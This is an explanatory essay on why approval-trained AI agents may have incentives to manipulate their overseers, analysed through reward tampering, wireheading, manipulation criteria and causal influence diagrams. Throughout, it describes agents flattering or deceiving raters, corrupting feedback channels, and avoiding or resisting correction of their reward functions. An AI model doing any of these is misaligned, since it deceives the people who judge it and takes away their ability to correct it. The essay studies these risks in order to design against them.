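# Incentives for Correction-Seeking AI Agents to Shape Their Overseers' Judgments

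## Agents that learn from approval, and why they might change the judge

Developers train many AI systems on human approval. People rate a system's outputs or pick the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred kind of behavior more common. The *overseer* is the person or group whose ratings, approval or corrections the system learns from or defers to. The system can score well by doing what its overseer already approves of, or through *overseer-shaping*, which means changing what the overseer approves of.

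AI safety researchers have argued for at least a decade that capable agents that learn from approval have a standing reason to influence the people who judge them. In the extreme case, an agent would do best by getting people to want whatever is easiest for it to provide. The argument's premises are mostly empirical, so researchers can check them one at a time.

### Reward, policy, horizon

Suppose a company uses an AI research assistant to write a weekly report, and a manager grades each report out of ten.

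The grade is the assistant's *reward*, a number it receives after an action. Training tries to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. In this case, the intended reward would encourage accurate and useful research, and the observed reward is the manager's grade. The two mostly agree if the manager is a good judge, but they differ when a report cites a fabricated source and the manager misses it.

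An agent's *policy* is the rule that takes its situation and returns an action. In a language model, the policy is the network itself. For instance, the model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) takes a problem and the steps written so far and produces the next step. Training adjusts the policy so that its outputs receive higher reward.

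The *optimization horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward counts when training reinforces an action, or when an agent picks one. The usual quantity is the return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0, only this week's grade matters for this week's report. With $\gamma$ near 1, a report that annoys the manager now but raises the grades of the next six months can come out ahead. In one of their training schemes Uesato and colleagues treated each step of a solution as its own episode (a stretch of activity that shares one reward), so every step had to earn its score on the spot. In another they kept or discarded whole solutions by the final answer alone.

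No manager can grade all the drafts that training needs, so developers use *reward learning*, which infers from human feedback what to reward the agent for. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a sample of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then use its predictions as the reward for training the agent. The manager's opinion still indirectly sets the target, and resets it whenever developers collect new ratings.

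An agent has an *instrumental reason* to bring something about when doing so helps it get reward, whatever the thing is worth in itself. Everitt and colleagues test for this by checking that the agent can cause the event and that the event raises the reward the agent observes. So the research assistant has an instrumental reason to get into a paid database if it can obtain a login and better sources lead to better grades. The same test applies to the manager's opinion of what a good report looks like. Researchers apply it to whole systems with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and its rewards.

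### Trained on approval, or planning for it

The term *correction-seeking agent* covers two rather different kinds of agent. One aims to win its overseer's approval, and the other aims to reach a state where the overseer no longer corrects it.

In the first, approval shapes the agent's behavior during training and plays no role afterward. For example, if reports that opened by praising the manager's earlier decisions tended to get an extra point, then after enough weeks the assistant would open that way by habit, and it need not represent grades at all. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this point about reinforcement learning in general. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main goal.

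The second kind plans for approval. This assistant uses a model of the manager to predict the grade each possible draft would get, then submits the draft with the highest predicted grade. Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the word "motivation" only for patterns like this, which favor an action because of a belief about its consequences.

The habit-driven assistant and the planner may be impossible to tell apart during training, since both produce the flattering opening, but they behave differently in new situations. Mallen's follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that motives matter because near-identical behavior in training can go with radically different outcomes in deployment. The habit-driven assistant will shape the manager mainly in ways that it stumbled on during training and that were rewarded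 there. The planner can work out a method that nobody has ever seen it use, such as slipping an article about how source-checking wastes time into the manager's reading list.

Today's systems probably mix the two. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen and published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports early signs of motives resembling reward-seeking in current models. A later Redwood post, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes these models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly centered on performing well in training and evaluations.

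*Corrigibility* is easy to confuse with correction-seeking, but it is a separate property. A corrigible agent accepts and assists correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers. If the manager tells the assistant to drop a line of research, a corrigible assistant drops it and helps undo what it has already set in motion. According to *The behavioral selection model*, practical alignment work today typically aims at something like this, with systems that do as instructed in each context, whereas some older discussions imagined an AI acting on its own view of the developer's long-term interest. A correction-seeking agent can look corrigible because its overseer rarely has to correct it, but corrections are also rare when the overseer has stopped objecting. Everitt and colleagues note that the two topics overlap when an agent blocks updates to its reward function, which is a form of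 reward tampering. An agent that leaves the update channel open but influences the person who sends the updates is a harder case. This case matters for the "basin of attraction" argument, which claims that overseers' corrections will pull a roughly corrigible agent toward full corrigibility.

### The argument in four premises

1. The agent's objective counts the judgment that the overseer actually gives.
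2. The agent's actions can move that judgment.
3. Some judgments are cheaper to satisfy than others.
4. Training or planning is strong enough, and looks far enough ahead, to find this out.

Therefore the agent has an instrumental reason to move the overseer's judgment, and to move it toward one that is cheaper to satisfy.

Premises 1 to 3 together describe an *influence incentive*, meaning that the agent can score higher on its objective by changing the judgment, provided the change raises the score by more than the effort of making it lowers the score. This incentive is a property of the objective, so it exists even for a system far too weak to exploit it. The argument needs Premise 4 to reach a conclusion about the agent itself.

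Premise 1 depends on which verdict the reward records. If the assistant's reward were whatever the manager would have said on the first day, then winning the manager over later would earn nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this by writing the reward function as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the evaluation. An objective then has to specify which $\theta$ does the judging. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses the user's state at the moment of each click, which the paper calls real-time reward. The paper interprets standard RLHF for language models as closer to judging by the final state, because raters compare responses after reading them, when the responses may already have influenced them. So premise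 1 looks true of a good deal of current practice, though designers could choose otherwise.

Premise 2 is hard to deny in its weak form, because the manager reads the reports and reading changes minds. We need evidence on how large the effect is and whether an agent can steer it to raise its score. Carroll and colleagues suggest that without special measures, RLHF may push a language model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Only some of these tactics change what the rater values, rather than what the rater believes about the answer being rated.

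As an example of premise 3, an assistant can earn each point with much less work from a manager who likes a confident summary than from one who checks every citation. Carroll and colleagues tell the story of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, and every rating she gives from then on is sincere.

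Premise 4 depends on the horizon, meaning how many weeks of grades the assistant's training counts. Suppose the assistant writes one report a week, and careful reports get a grade of 8. It could instead use its first report to argue that source-checking is a waste of time. The manager dislikes that report and gives it a 6, but is persuaded, and gives the quicker reports that follow a 9. Over $n$ weeks, the careful assistant collects $8n$ and the persuader collects $6 + 9(n-1) = 9n - 3$. The persuader's total is higher only when $n$ is greater than 3, so an assistant whose training counts only three weeks of grades gains nothing from persuasion.

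Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which a recommender can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob initially hates them, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to expose him every time. Longer horizons don't always strengthen such incentives, though. Clickbait brings immediate reward, while the user's loss of trust in the recommendations shows up only over a longer horizon, so a system that looks one step ahead may favor clickbait where a more far-sighted one would not.

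A long horizon is also not enough. *The behavioral selection model* argues that many current models likely finish training without certain kinds of reward hacking (getting reward in ways the designers did not intend) that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. For an assistant that runs on habit, premise 4 therefore requires that training sample the persuasive report and that the later grades feed back to it. A planner must instead model the manager well enough to foresee the change of mind, and must care about grades that far off. Redwood Research treats this last requirement as a question of how long the agent thinks its episode is. An AI that regards its whole deployment as one episode could benefit from schemes that would be useless to one that seeks the return on a single action.

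### From wireheading to Russell's recommenders

The idea that a learner might pursue a reward signal and neglect what the signal represents comes from a rat experiment. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner ran wires to the reward centers of rats' brains and let the rats send current through them by pressing a bar. The rats quickly became addicted, to the point of forgetting to eat and sleep. AI researchers adopted the word *wireheading* for agents that interfere with their own reward signal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking exploits a reward that accurately measures the wrong thing, whereas a wireheading agent interferes with the measurement itself.

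Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked this idea out for idealized agents with access to a "delusion box", a device the agent can program to alter its inputs before they arrive. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to the rat's wire. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than $P$, because a working box delivers the maximum reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1 - P)$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when $P$ exceeds $1/(2 - \bar r)$. For example, an agent that expects half the maximum reward without the box uses it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box is real. Of the four kinds of agent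 that Ring and Orseau compared, only one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A clever enough program would set its sensors to report wins instead of playing. The paper then considers agents that learn what people value from evidence, and notes that they may tamper with the evidence so that it points to goals that are easier to satisfy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) extends the concern to human judges. It describes wireheading as especially worrying when a human is in the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. According to *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), when reward comes from human feedback, the wireheading happens in the user rather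 than the machine.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought a version of this argument to a wide public in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His example was the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which typically aim to maximize clicks. Russell claimed that such an algorithm does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like, because it can more reliably choose items that a predictable user will click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he blamed the process for the resurgence of fascism, among other things.

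Predictability is one reason a judgment can be easy to satisfy, because the algorithm wastes fewer guesses. Russell (2022) later made the point more generally in the essay *If We Succeed*. He warned that a machine may gradually mold a person's preferences in directions that make them easier to satisfy, and compared this to what culture and propaganda already do on behalf of existing power structures. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, built their formal model around this more general version.

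The political half of the 2019 claim is much weaker than the argument behind it. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system must behave as Russell describes but doubts that existing ones do. It argues that making people more predictable is difficult, so any gain from doing so would probably be lost in the noise next to the larger gain from serving the tastes people already have. It also distinguishes changing what people want from introducing them to a new video channel, after which they click on its sequels. That seems right, and the doubt applies to premise 4. The way to settle it is to run experiments on trained recommenders.

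An agent can have an incentive to change its judge without being hostile. Ring and Orseau remark that an agent which reprograms its own reward is, from its own perspective, just doing its job. Russell insists that the trouble comes from objectives people put in, so one need not posit an emergent consciousness that makes up its own. The research assistant in the example has nothing against its manager, but its score goes up when the manager stops asking for sources. This would be true even of an assistant that had never written a dishonest sentence.

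An agent with an instrumental reason to change its judge may still not try, and may fail if it does, because that reason is only one of several pressures on it. Honest work may be the easier way to get a good grade while the agent can meet the manager's standards, and people push back when they notice someone trying to influence them. Everitt and colleagues say that such instrumental goals will matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, but decline to specify what kind of agent that would take.

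## Teaching, persuading, manipulating and tampering

A manager may give the research assistant a higher grade this week than last because the report was better, or because the manager fell for a flattering report, learned something, or stopped caring about sources. Or someone may have altered the grade after the manager entered it. Only some of these are changes in the manager's judgment, and only some of those changes are objectionable.

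### Raising a grade without better work

Let $x$ be the report, $\theta$ the manager's state of mind and $R_\theta(x)$ the grade the manager gives. The grade reaches the training process through a channel $c$, such as a web form with a rule for missing entries, so the assistant's reward is

$$r = c\big(R_\theta(x)\big).$$

The assistant shapes the manager's judgment when it changes $\theta$ in a way that would make the manager grade the same report differently. One could check for this by giving the manager an old report to grade again without announcing it, though a fair check also needs an estimate of how the manager's grading would have changed without the assistant.

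Flattery usually acts through $x$ alone. The manager already liked praise, the assistant supplies it, and the old report would still get its old grade. The assistant exploits the manager's judgment without changing it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender that steers users into a long video series, exploiting their existing tendency to continue with something they have already spent hours on.

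The assistant can also change what the manager believes. Suppose the manager values accuracy just as much as before but now believes a database is reliable because the assistant said so. Every report that cites the database then gets a better grade. This is teaching if the database is reliable and deception if the assistant knows it isn't. The assistant can also mislead without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues point out that you can keep someone from flying by telling them about real, recent plane crashes.

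Changing the manager's preferences goes further. The manager knows that the sources are weak but no longer minds, much as Alice ended up sincerely content with eating badly.

Finally, the assistant can corrupt the feedback channel without influencing the manager's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, illustrates the difference with a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through him, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. He changed the officer's beliefs but bypassed the psychiatrist's judgment. An assistant would likewise bypass its manager's judgment if it learned that the system records ungraded reports as tens and began submitting its work during the manager's vacations.

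Overseer-shaping covers changes to an overseer's beliefs and preferences. *Feedback tampering* is a broader term for influencing the feedback that trains an agent so that the feedback no longer reflects what the user intends. An agent can do that in any of these ways.

The boundaries are not always clear. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers: passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A new belief about the database changes a practical goal immediately but may never affect the manager's values. Flattery can also become shaping if, after a year of it, the manager finds an unflattering report rude.

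The distinctions still matter because a remedy for one route may not work on another. For instance, rewarding the assistant according to the manager's first-day judgment addresses only changes to the manager's beliefs and preferences. The assistant could still use flattery that would have worked on the first day, and it could still exploit the rule about ungraded reports.

### Incentive, ability, intention and side effect

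A system can have an influence incentive and never act on it. Carroll and colleagues list reasons why, including limited data, too little training, and a training process that settles on another good-enough strategy.

A system's incentive to influence people depends partly on its ability to do so. One that can barely affect people has little to gain from trying, whereas one that can change them easily will often have an incentive to. But a system can have the ability without the incentive. An assistant that got a fixed grade for delivering on time, for example, might be able to talk its manager into almost anything but would gain nothing by it.

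*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys someone else's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage standing, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect that he foresaw but did not intend.

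The test works well on the assistant that uses its first weekly report to argue against source-checking, which earns it $9n - 3$ over $n$ weeks. If the manager were going to lose interest in sources anyway, the assistant could write a careful first report, get an 8 for it, and still collect 9s afterward, for a total of $9n - 1$. It would drop the persuasive report, so it wrote that report to change the manager's mind. Another assistant writes short reports because they get better grades that week, and after a year the manager has lost all patience with long documents. This assistant would have written short reports even if the manager had been bound to lose patience anyway, so the manager's impatience is a side effect.

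The formal version allows for agents that have several reasons at once. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends a set of outcomes $Y$, in a set of circumstances $W$, if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\Big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ were the same as under $\pi$. Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller $Y$ or $W$ satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects.

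One of their examples is a "manipulative" recommender. Half its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and all will watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive. The system scores 1 whenever a user watches, so showing people what they prefer and showing them addictive videos are equally good policies. By this test, if the system picks the addictive videos, it intends users to watch. But users' tastes don't change in this model, so the system exploits their judgment without shaping it.

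Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. Causal influence diagrams use the same condition for incentives. However, an incentive concerns what an optimal agent would gain from controlling something, while an intention concerns why a particular agent acted as it did.

One can also look for intentions in behavior alone, by fixing an outcome and watching whether the behavior changes. Ward and colleagues tried this informally on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Instructed to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user had already said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple". A similar test for the research assistant would be to tell it that the manager no longer reads citations and see whether its remarks about citations disappear.

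The test can mislead, however. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence more likely alerted the model to what the text was, or tipped the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Applied naively, the test would instead imply that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

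The definition also fits agents that plan much better than agents that act from habit. An assistant that flatters its manager because flattery earned points in training may go on flattering whatever anyone tells it about the manager. By this test it doesn't intend to influence the manager, yet the influence is hardly an accident, since training selected for it. The encyclopedia raises the same puzzle about an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps whichever gets more people to buy. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, and others blame a careless designer. In practice, knowing an agent's intention helps an overseer predict its behavior, because an agent that is trying to change the overseer's mind will look for another way when the overseer blocks the first.

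### Criteria for illegitimate influence

Some influence on overseers is welcome. If the assistant shows the manager that a favorite journal has been faking its peer reviews, the manager ought to grade differently from then on. Banning all influence would keep the assistant from being useful, so the difficulty is to say which influence is illegitimate.

In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable, and later essays in the same sequence claim that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. Ammann judges a change by its process, because people whose values have changed will judge the result by their new values. One man suspects that he is missing something in jazz and listens for weeks until he loves it. Another person joins a cult that venerates jazz and comes to love it after psychological pressure and drugs. The two cases differ in how far each person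 directed the process and could have slowed or stopped it. Someone who comes to love jazz as their video feed gradually fills with it falls in between.

Other writers identify manipulation by its covertness. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is likely to be a prerequisite, since a person who knows about an influence can resist it or agree to it. Recent work on language models still uses this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, separates manipulation from persuasion largely by whether the influence hides its purpose or gets around deliberate scrutiny. Good teaching is mostly open, although a teacher who disguises fractions as a card game is being a little covert, which is acceptable. A therapist's client may not know which technique the therapist is using in a given session, but has asked for the change and can leave. Nagging and guilt trips, by contrast,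 are manipulative but obvious. The criterion is also hard to apply to AI. Hardly anyone understands how these systems work, so by a strict standard nearly all their influence is covert.

A related criterion is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this includes subliminal advertising and hypnosis but excludes most ordinary manipulation. If it covers any influence that isn't rational argument, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. It also doesn't easily cover an AI that tells the truth selectively, because the listener reasons correctly from true premises.

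Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a case in which Anna argues with Bob about abortion. She knows facts about fetal development that would make him doubt her view, but she thinks he would be wrong to doubt it and doesn't mention them. Breakey holds that she wrongs him, even though she is sincere and her arguments are sound, because her method fails a "sunlight test" by working only if Bob doesn't know about it. Breakey considers omissions innocent when the listener expects them, as with a salesperson, or when time is short. A science teacher needn't bring up conspiracy theories.

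By this standard, the research assistant may leave a contrary study out of a one-page report, because a report that short must leave out nearly everything. But Breakey notes that this excuse is weaker when people talk at length or repeatedly, and the assistant reports every week. The assistant may also be in a worse position than Anna, because she believes her conclusion, while an assistant that picks facts to earn a good grade need not believe its own.

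Another possible test is whether the influence harms the person. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms you if you would have been better off on balance without it. By this definition, the teacher does no harm, and neither does software that reorders math exercises to improve learning, which would be useless if it didn't change students' beliefs. But the test probably also permits some manipulation. The encyclopedia gives the example of a friend who uses a manipulative trick to keep a woman from going back to an abusive partner. She is better off, but an honest way would still have been preferable. Harm is also a poor guide when preferences change, because one has to decide whether the old or the new preferences measure how well off the person is.

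The remaining idea is to ask the people affected. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and afterward ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval afterward is weak evidence on its own. The 2026 post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* observes that a brainwashed person would by definition be glad of it. Approval beforehand is better evidence, but requiring it would rule out some good teaching, because a child can't endorse a love of algebra in advance. The therapist does well on both measures, since the client approves beforehand, can stop at any point, and is usually glad afterward.

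A person's approval afterward is evidence only if the process left them able to disapprove. The 2025 post *Legitimate Deliberation* draws a similar distinction between endorsement and legitimacy. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs if she expects that she would adopt them on learning what they are. Legitimacy is the standard that such endorsements are meant to track, though they can fail to. An AI that searched for whatever people would endorse most would probably find a flaw in how they decide what to endorse. The post also describes an AI that treats all its future feedback as correct. Such an AI may well manipulate people if it can foresee that they will approve once the manipulation has worked. The post proposes that the AI discount feedback it would get by manipulating people, which requires it to know what counts as manipulation.

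### Who draws the line?

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* argues that there may be no principled line between counsel and manipulation, and that we call an influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. According to the post, these words rest on an intuition that free will has no causes, so that a person's choice is either truly their own or somebody else's. But every desire has causes, and the intuition makes less sense the better an AI can model a person.

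The post considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with each. In 2024, Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, penalizing an AI for any change to a person's values, but he conceded that this would discourage it from even discussing the history of philosophy. Another option is an AI that supplies information without caring what people conclude. But a good explainer notices when you are confused and tries other approaches until you understand, which requires caring what you end up believing.

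That leaves human judgment about which interactions are good, but the assistant can have an incentive to influence that judgment too. Suppose the company appoints a panel to decide when the assistant has manipulated the manager, and the panel's rulings affect the assistant's reward. The panel is then another overseer, and the assistant could gain by changing the panel's idea of manipulation. The panel may well rely on summaries that the assistant wrote. The post raises the concern that an AI could gradually shift norms in the direction it wants while regarding each step as helpful advice.

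One reply is that we can rule out clear cases without a complete definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions and shades gradually into other kinds of influence, but that there are clear cases at both ends. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law. Without a theory of education, we can still forbid an assistant to edit its recorded grades, invent a study or threaten the manager. Designs that forbid an agent to manipulate its overseers depend on this kind of reply.

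It seems right but incomplete. The objection shows that the line is blurred and that people draw it, but inventing a study still clearly crosses it. However, laws mostly deal with people and firms, which do not search systematically for gaps in the law, whereas a capable agent with an influence incentive might. *Legitimate Deliberation* warns that ruling out many methods of manipulating people while missing some can easily be catastrophic, and suggests that an AI should be cautious wherever plausible ways of extending the rules conflict. This caution would also help with the gradual shifts, which happen mostly in the gray area. But an assistant this cautious would also hold back in some cases where the manager is wrong and needs persuading.

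## Feedback tampering in causal influence diagrams

A rule against manipulating overseers needs a definition of manipulation, and any definition will have gaps. Designers can also try to build an agent that gains nothing by changing its overseer's judgment. Whether a design achieves this depends first on whether its objective counts the judgment the overseer actually gives (premise 1). Designers can check this on paper by drawing a diagram of what affects what.

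### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* consists of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. A square node represents a decision the agent makes. A diamond, or utility node, represents a quantity the agent tries to maximize, such as reward. A round node, or chance node, represents any other relevant variable, such as a user's opinions. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides.

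Decision analysts had long used such diagrams to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict how a system will behave when trained on a given objective. Researchers have since applied the framework to deception and manipulation, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026).

One example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender that picks posts to maximize clicks. Arrows run from the posts to the user's opinions, from those opinions to clicks, and directly from the posts to clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks by showing people what interests them, but not by changing their opinions.

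Roughly, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its influence on that variable matters to its utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable, and the other affects the world in every other way. If the choice in the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has the incentive.

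In symbols, let $X$ be the variable, $d$ some alternative decision, and $X_d$ the value that $X$ would have taken under $d$. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the agent's total utility if $X$ takes that value while everything else goes on as before. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} \mid o\,\big],$$

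where $o$ is what the agent observes when it decides.

The research assistant's ten-week plan can be treated as one decision. With the same grades as before, careful reports earn 80 and the persuasive plan earns 87, so persuasion is optimal. Suppose the assistant followed the persuasive plan, but the manager held the opinion they would have had under the careful plan. If that manager, who still cares about sources, gave each quick report a 5, the total would fall to 51. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the manager's opinion.

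Over two weeks, the careful plan is optimal, with a total of 16. If a persuaded manager would still give careful reports an 8, swapping in that manager's opinion leaves the total at 16, so the incentive to change the manager's opinion disappears.

The graphical criterion is much simpler than the definition. A diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the utility, so swapping in another value of $X_d$ does not change the utility. With such a path, some choice of parameters always produces the incentive. For example, if every variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is zero, the agent gets 1 for choosing 1, but would get 0 if the variable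 took the value it would have had under 0.

A diagram "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers consistent with its arrows would create that incentive, but the actual numbers may not. The ten-week and two-week assistants have the same diagram, but only the ten-week assistant has the incentive. Similarly, an agent whose reward is already at its maximum in every situation has no reason to tamper with it, whatever the arrows. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it.

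Premise 1 of the four-premise argument corresponds to the arrow from the overseer's judgment to the agent's utility, and premise 2 to the arrow from the agent's decision to that judgment. Premises 3 and 4, that judgments are easy to shape and horizons are long, depend on numerical values. The argument therefore fails if either arrow is removed, and if both are present, it still depends on premises 3 and 4.

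### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area. At each time step the agent receives

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal}),$$

where each parameter $\Theta$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The designers have made a mistake, and the initial parameters reward rocks instead of diamonds. A tile marked "user" corrects this. When the agent steps on it, the diamond parameter becomes $+1$ and the rock parameter $-1$. Two other tiles hold the parameters themselves, and stepping on one flips its sign.

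Suppose the grid contains two rocks and one diamond. An agent that avoids all the special tiles and gathers the rocks gets 2 per step, although the intended reward is −2. If it visits the user and then gathers the diamond, it gets only 1. Correction lowers the agent's reward because there are fewer diamonds than rocks. An optimal standard agent instead flips the diamond parameter, so that both parameters are $+1$, and collects everything for a reward of 3.

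In the diagram, the agent's first action affects the next reward by two routes. One runs through the state of the grid, and the other through the parameters:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The user cares about where the diamonds are and rarely about the parameters, so the designers want the agent to earn its reward by influencing the state. Because of the arrows through $\Theta_2$, the agent may also have an incentive to tamper.

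The designers of the grid assumed that the agent would meet the user and leave the parameter tiles alone, and that the reward would then come to match what they intended. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as making such an assumption fail, so walking around the user counts as tampering even though nothing in the grid itself marks it as cheating. Avoiding the user blocks feedback that would have corrected the reward, while stepping on a parameter tile rewrites the reward directly.

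### Judging the future by today's reward

One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. He had the agent evaluate possible futures with the reward function it has now. At time $k$, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

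The agent can't influence $\Theta_k$, because it was already set when the agent chose its action. Changing future parameters no longer raises the score the agent gives future outcomes.

If somebody changes the function an agent uses to judge outcomes, the agent may undo its earlier work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area in the morning and remove them in the afternoon. How it responds to this possibility depends on whether it takes the change into account when it plans.

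Suppose that it does. It currently wants rocks, and it can predict that after meeting the user it will want diamonds and will stop gathering rocks. By today's standard that is a bad outcome. Its plan therefore has a path from today's action, through tomorrow's parameters and tomorrow's action, to a reward that it cares about today:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

An optimal agent of this kind gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the parameter tiles. Although it no longer has an incentive to change its reward function to give higher rewards, it has an incentive to protect a mistaken reward function from correction. Steve Omohundro made the general argument in 2008 that agents will want to preserve their goals so that their future actions serve those goals.

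Now suppose the agent plans as though it will keep pursuing its current reward function even if the parameters change. In its plan, tomorrow's action depends on today's parameters, so there is no path from $\Theta_2$ to anything it values. It is therefore indifferent to correction and neither avoids the user nor seeks the user out. In this grid, it meets the user on its way, accepts the correction, and gathers the diamond.

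Designers who mainly fear accidental changes to the reward function may prefer the agent that protects it, while those who expect to revise it should prefer the agent that ignores changes. Which agent they get might depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best known actions will follow, may naturally ignore such changes. Some variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may naturally take them into account.

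These results rest on assumptions that are easy to miss.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if other people can inspect the function. For example, an assistant that negotiates with suppliers might gain by rewriting its reward function if suppliers would offer better terms to an assistant with a visibly cooperative objective.

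For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world will develop. Suppose a manager's revisions to a grading scheme tend to reveal which projects the company is about to cancel. The assistant could then tamper with the scheme to learn from the manager's reaction. An agent that plans as if it will never see later reward functions doesn't have this problem.

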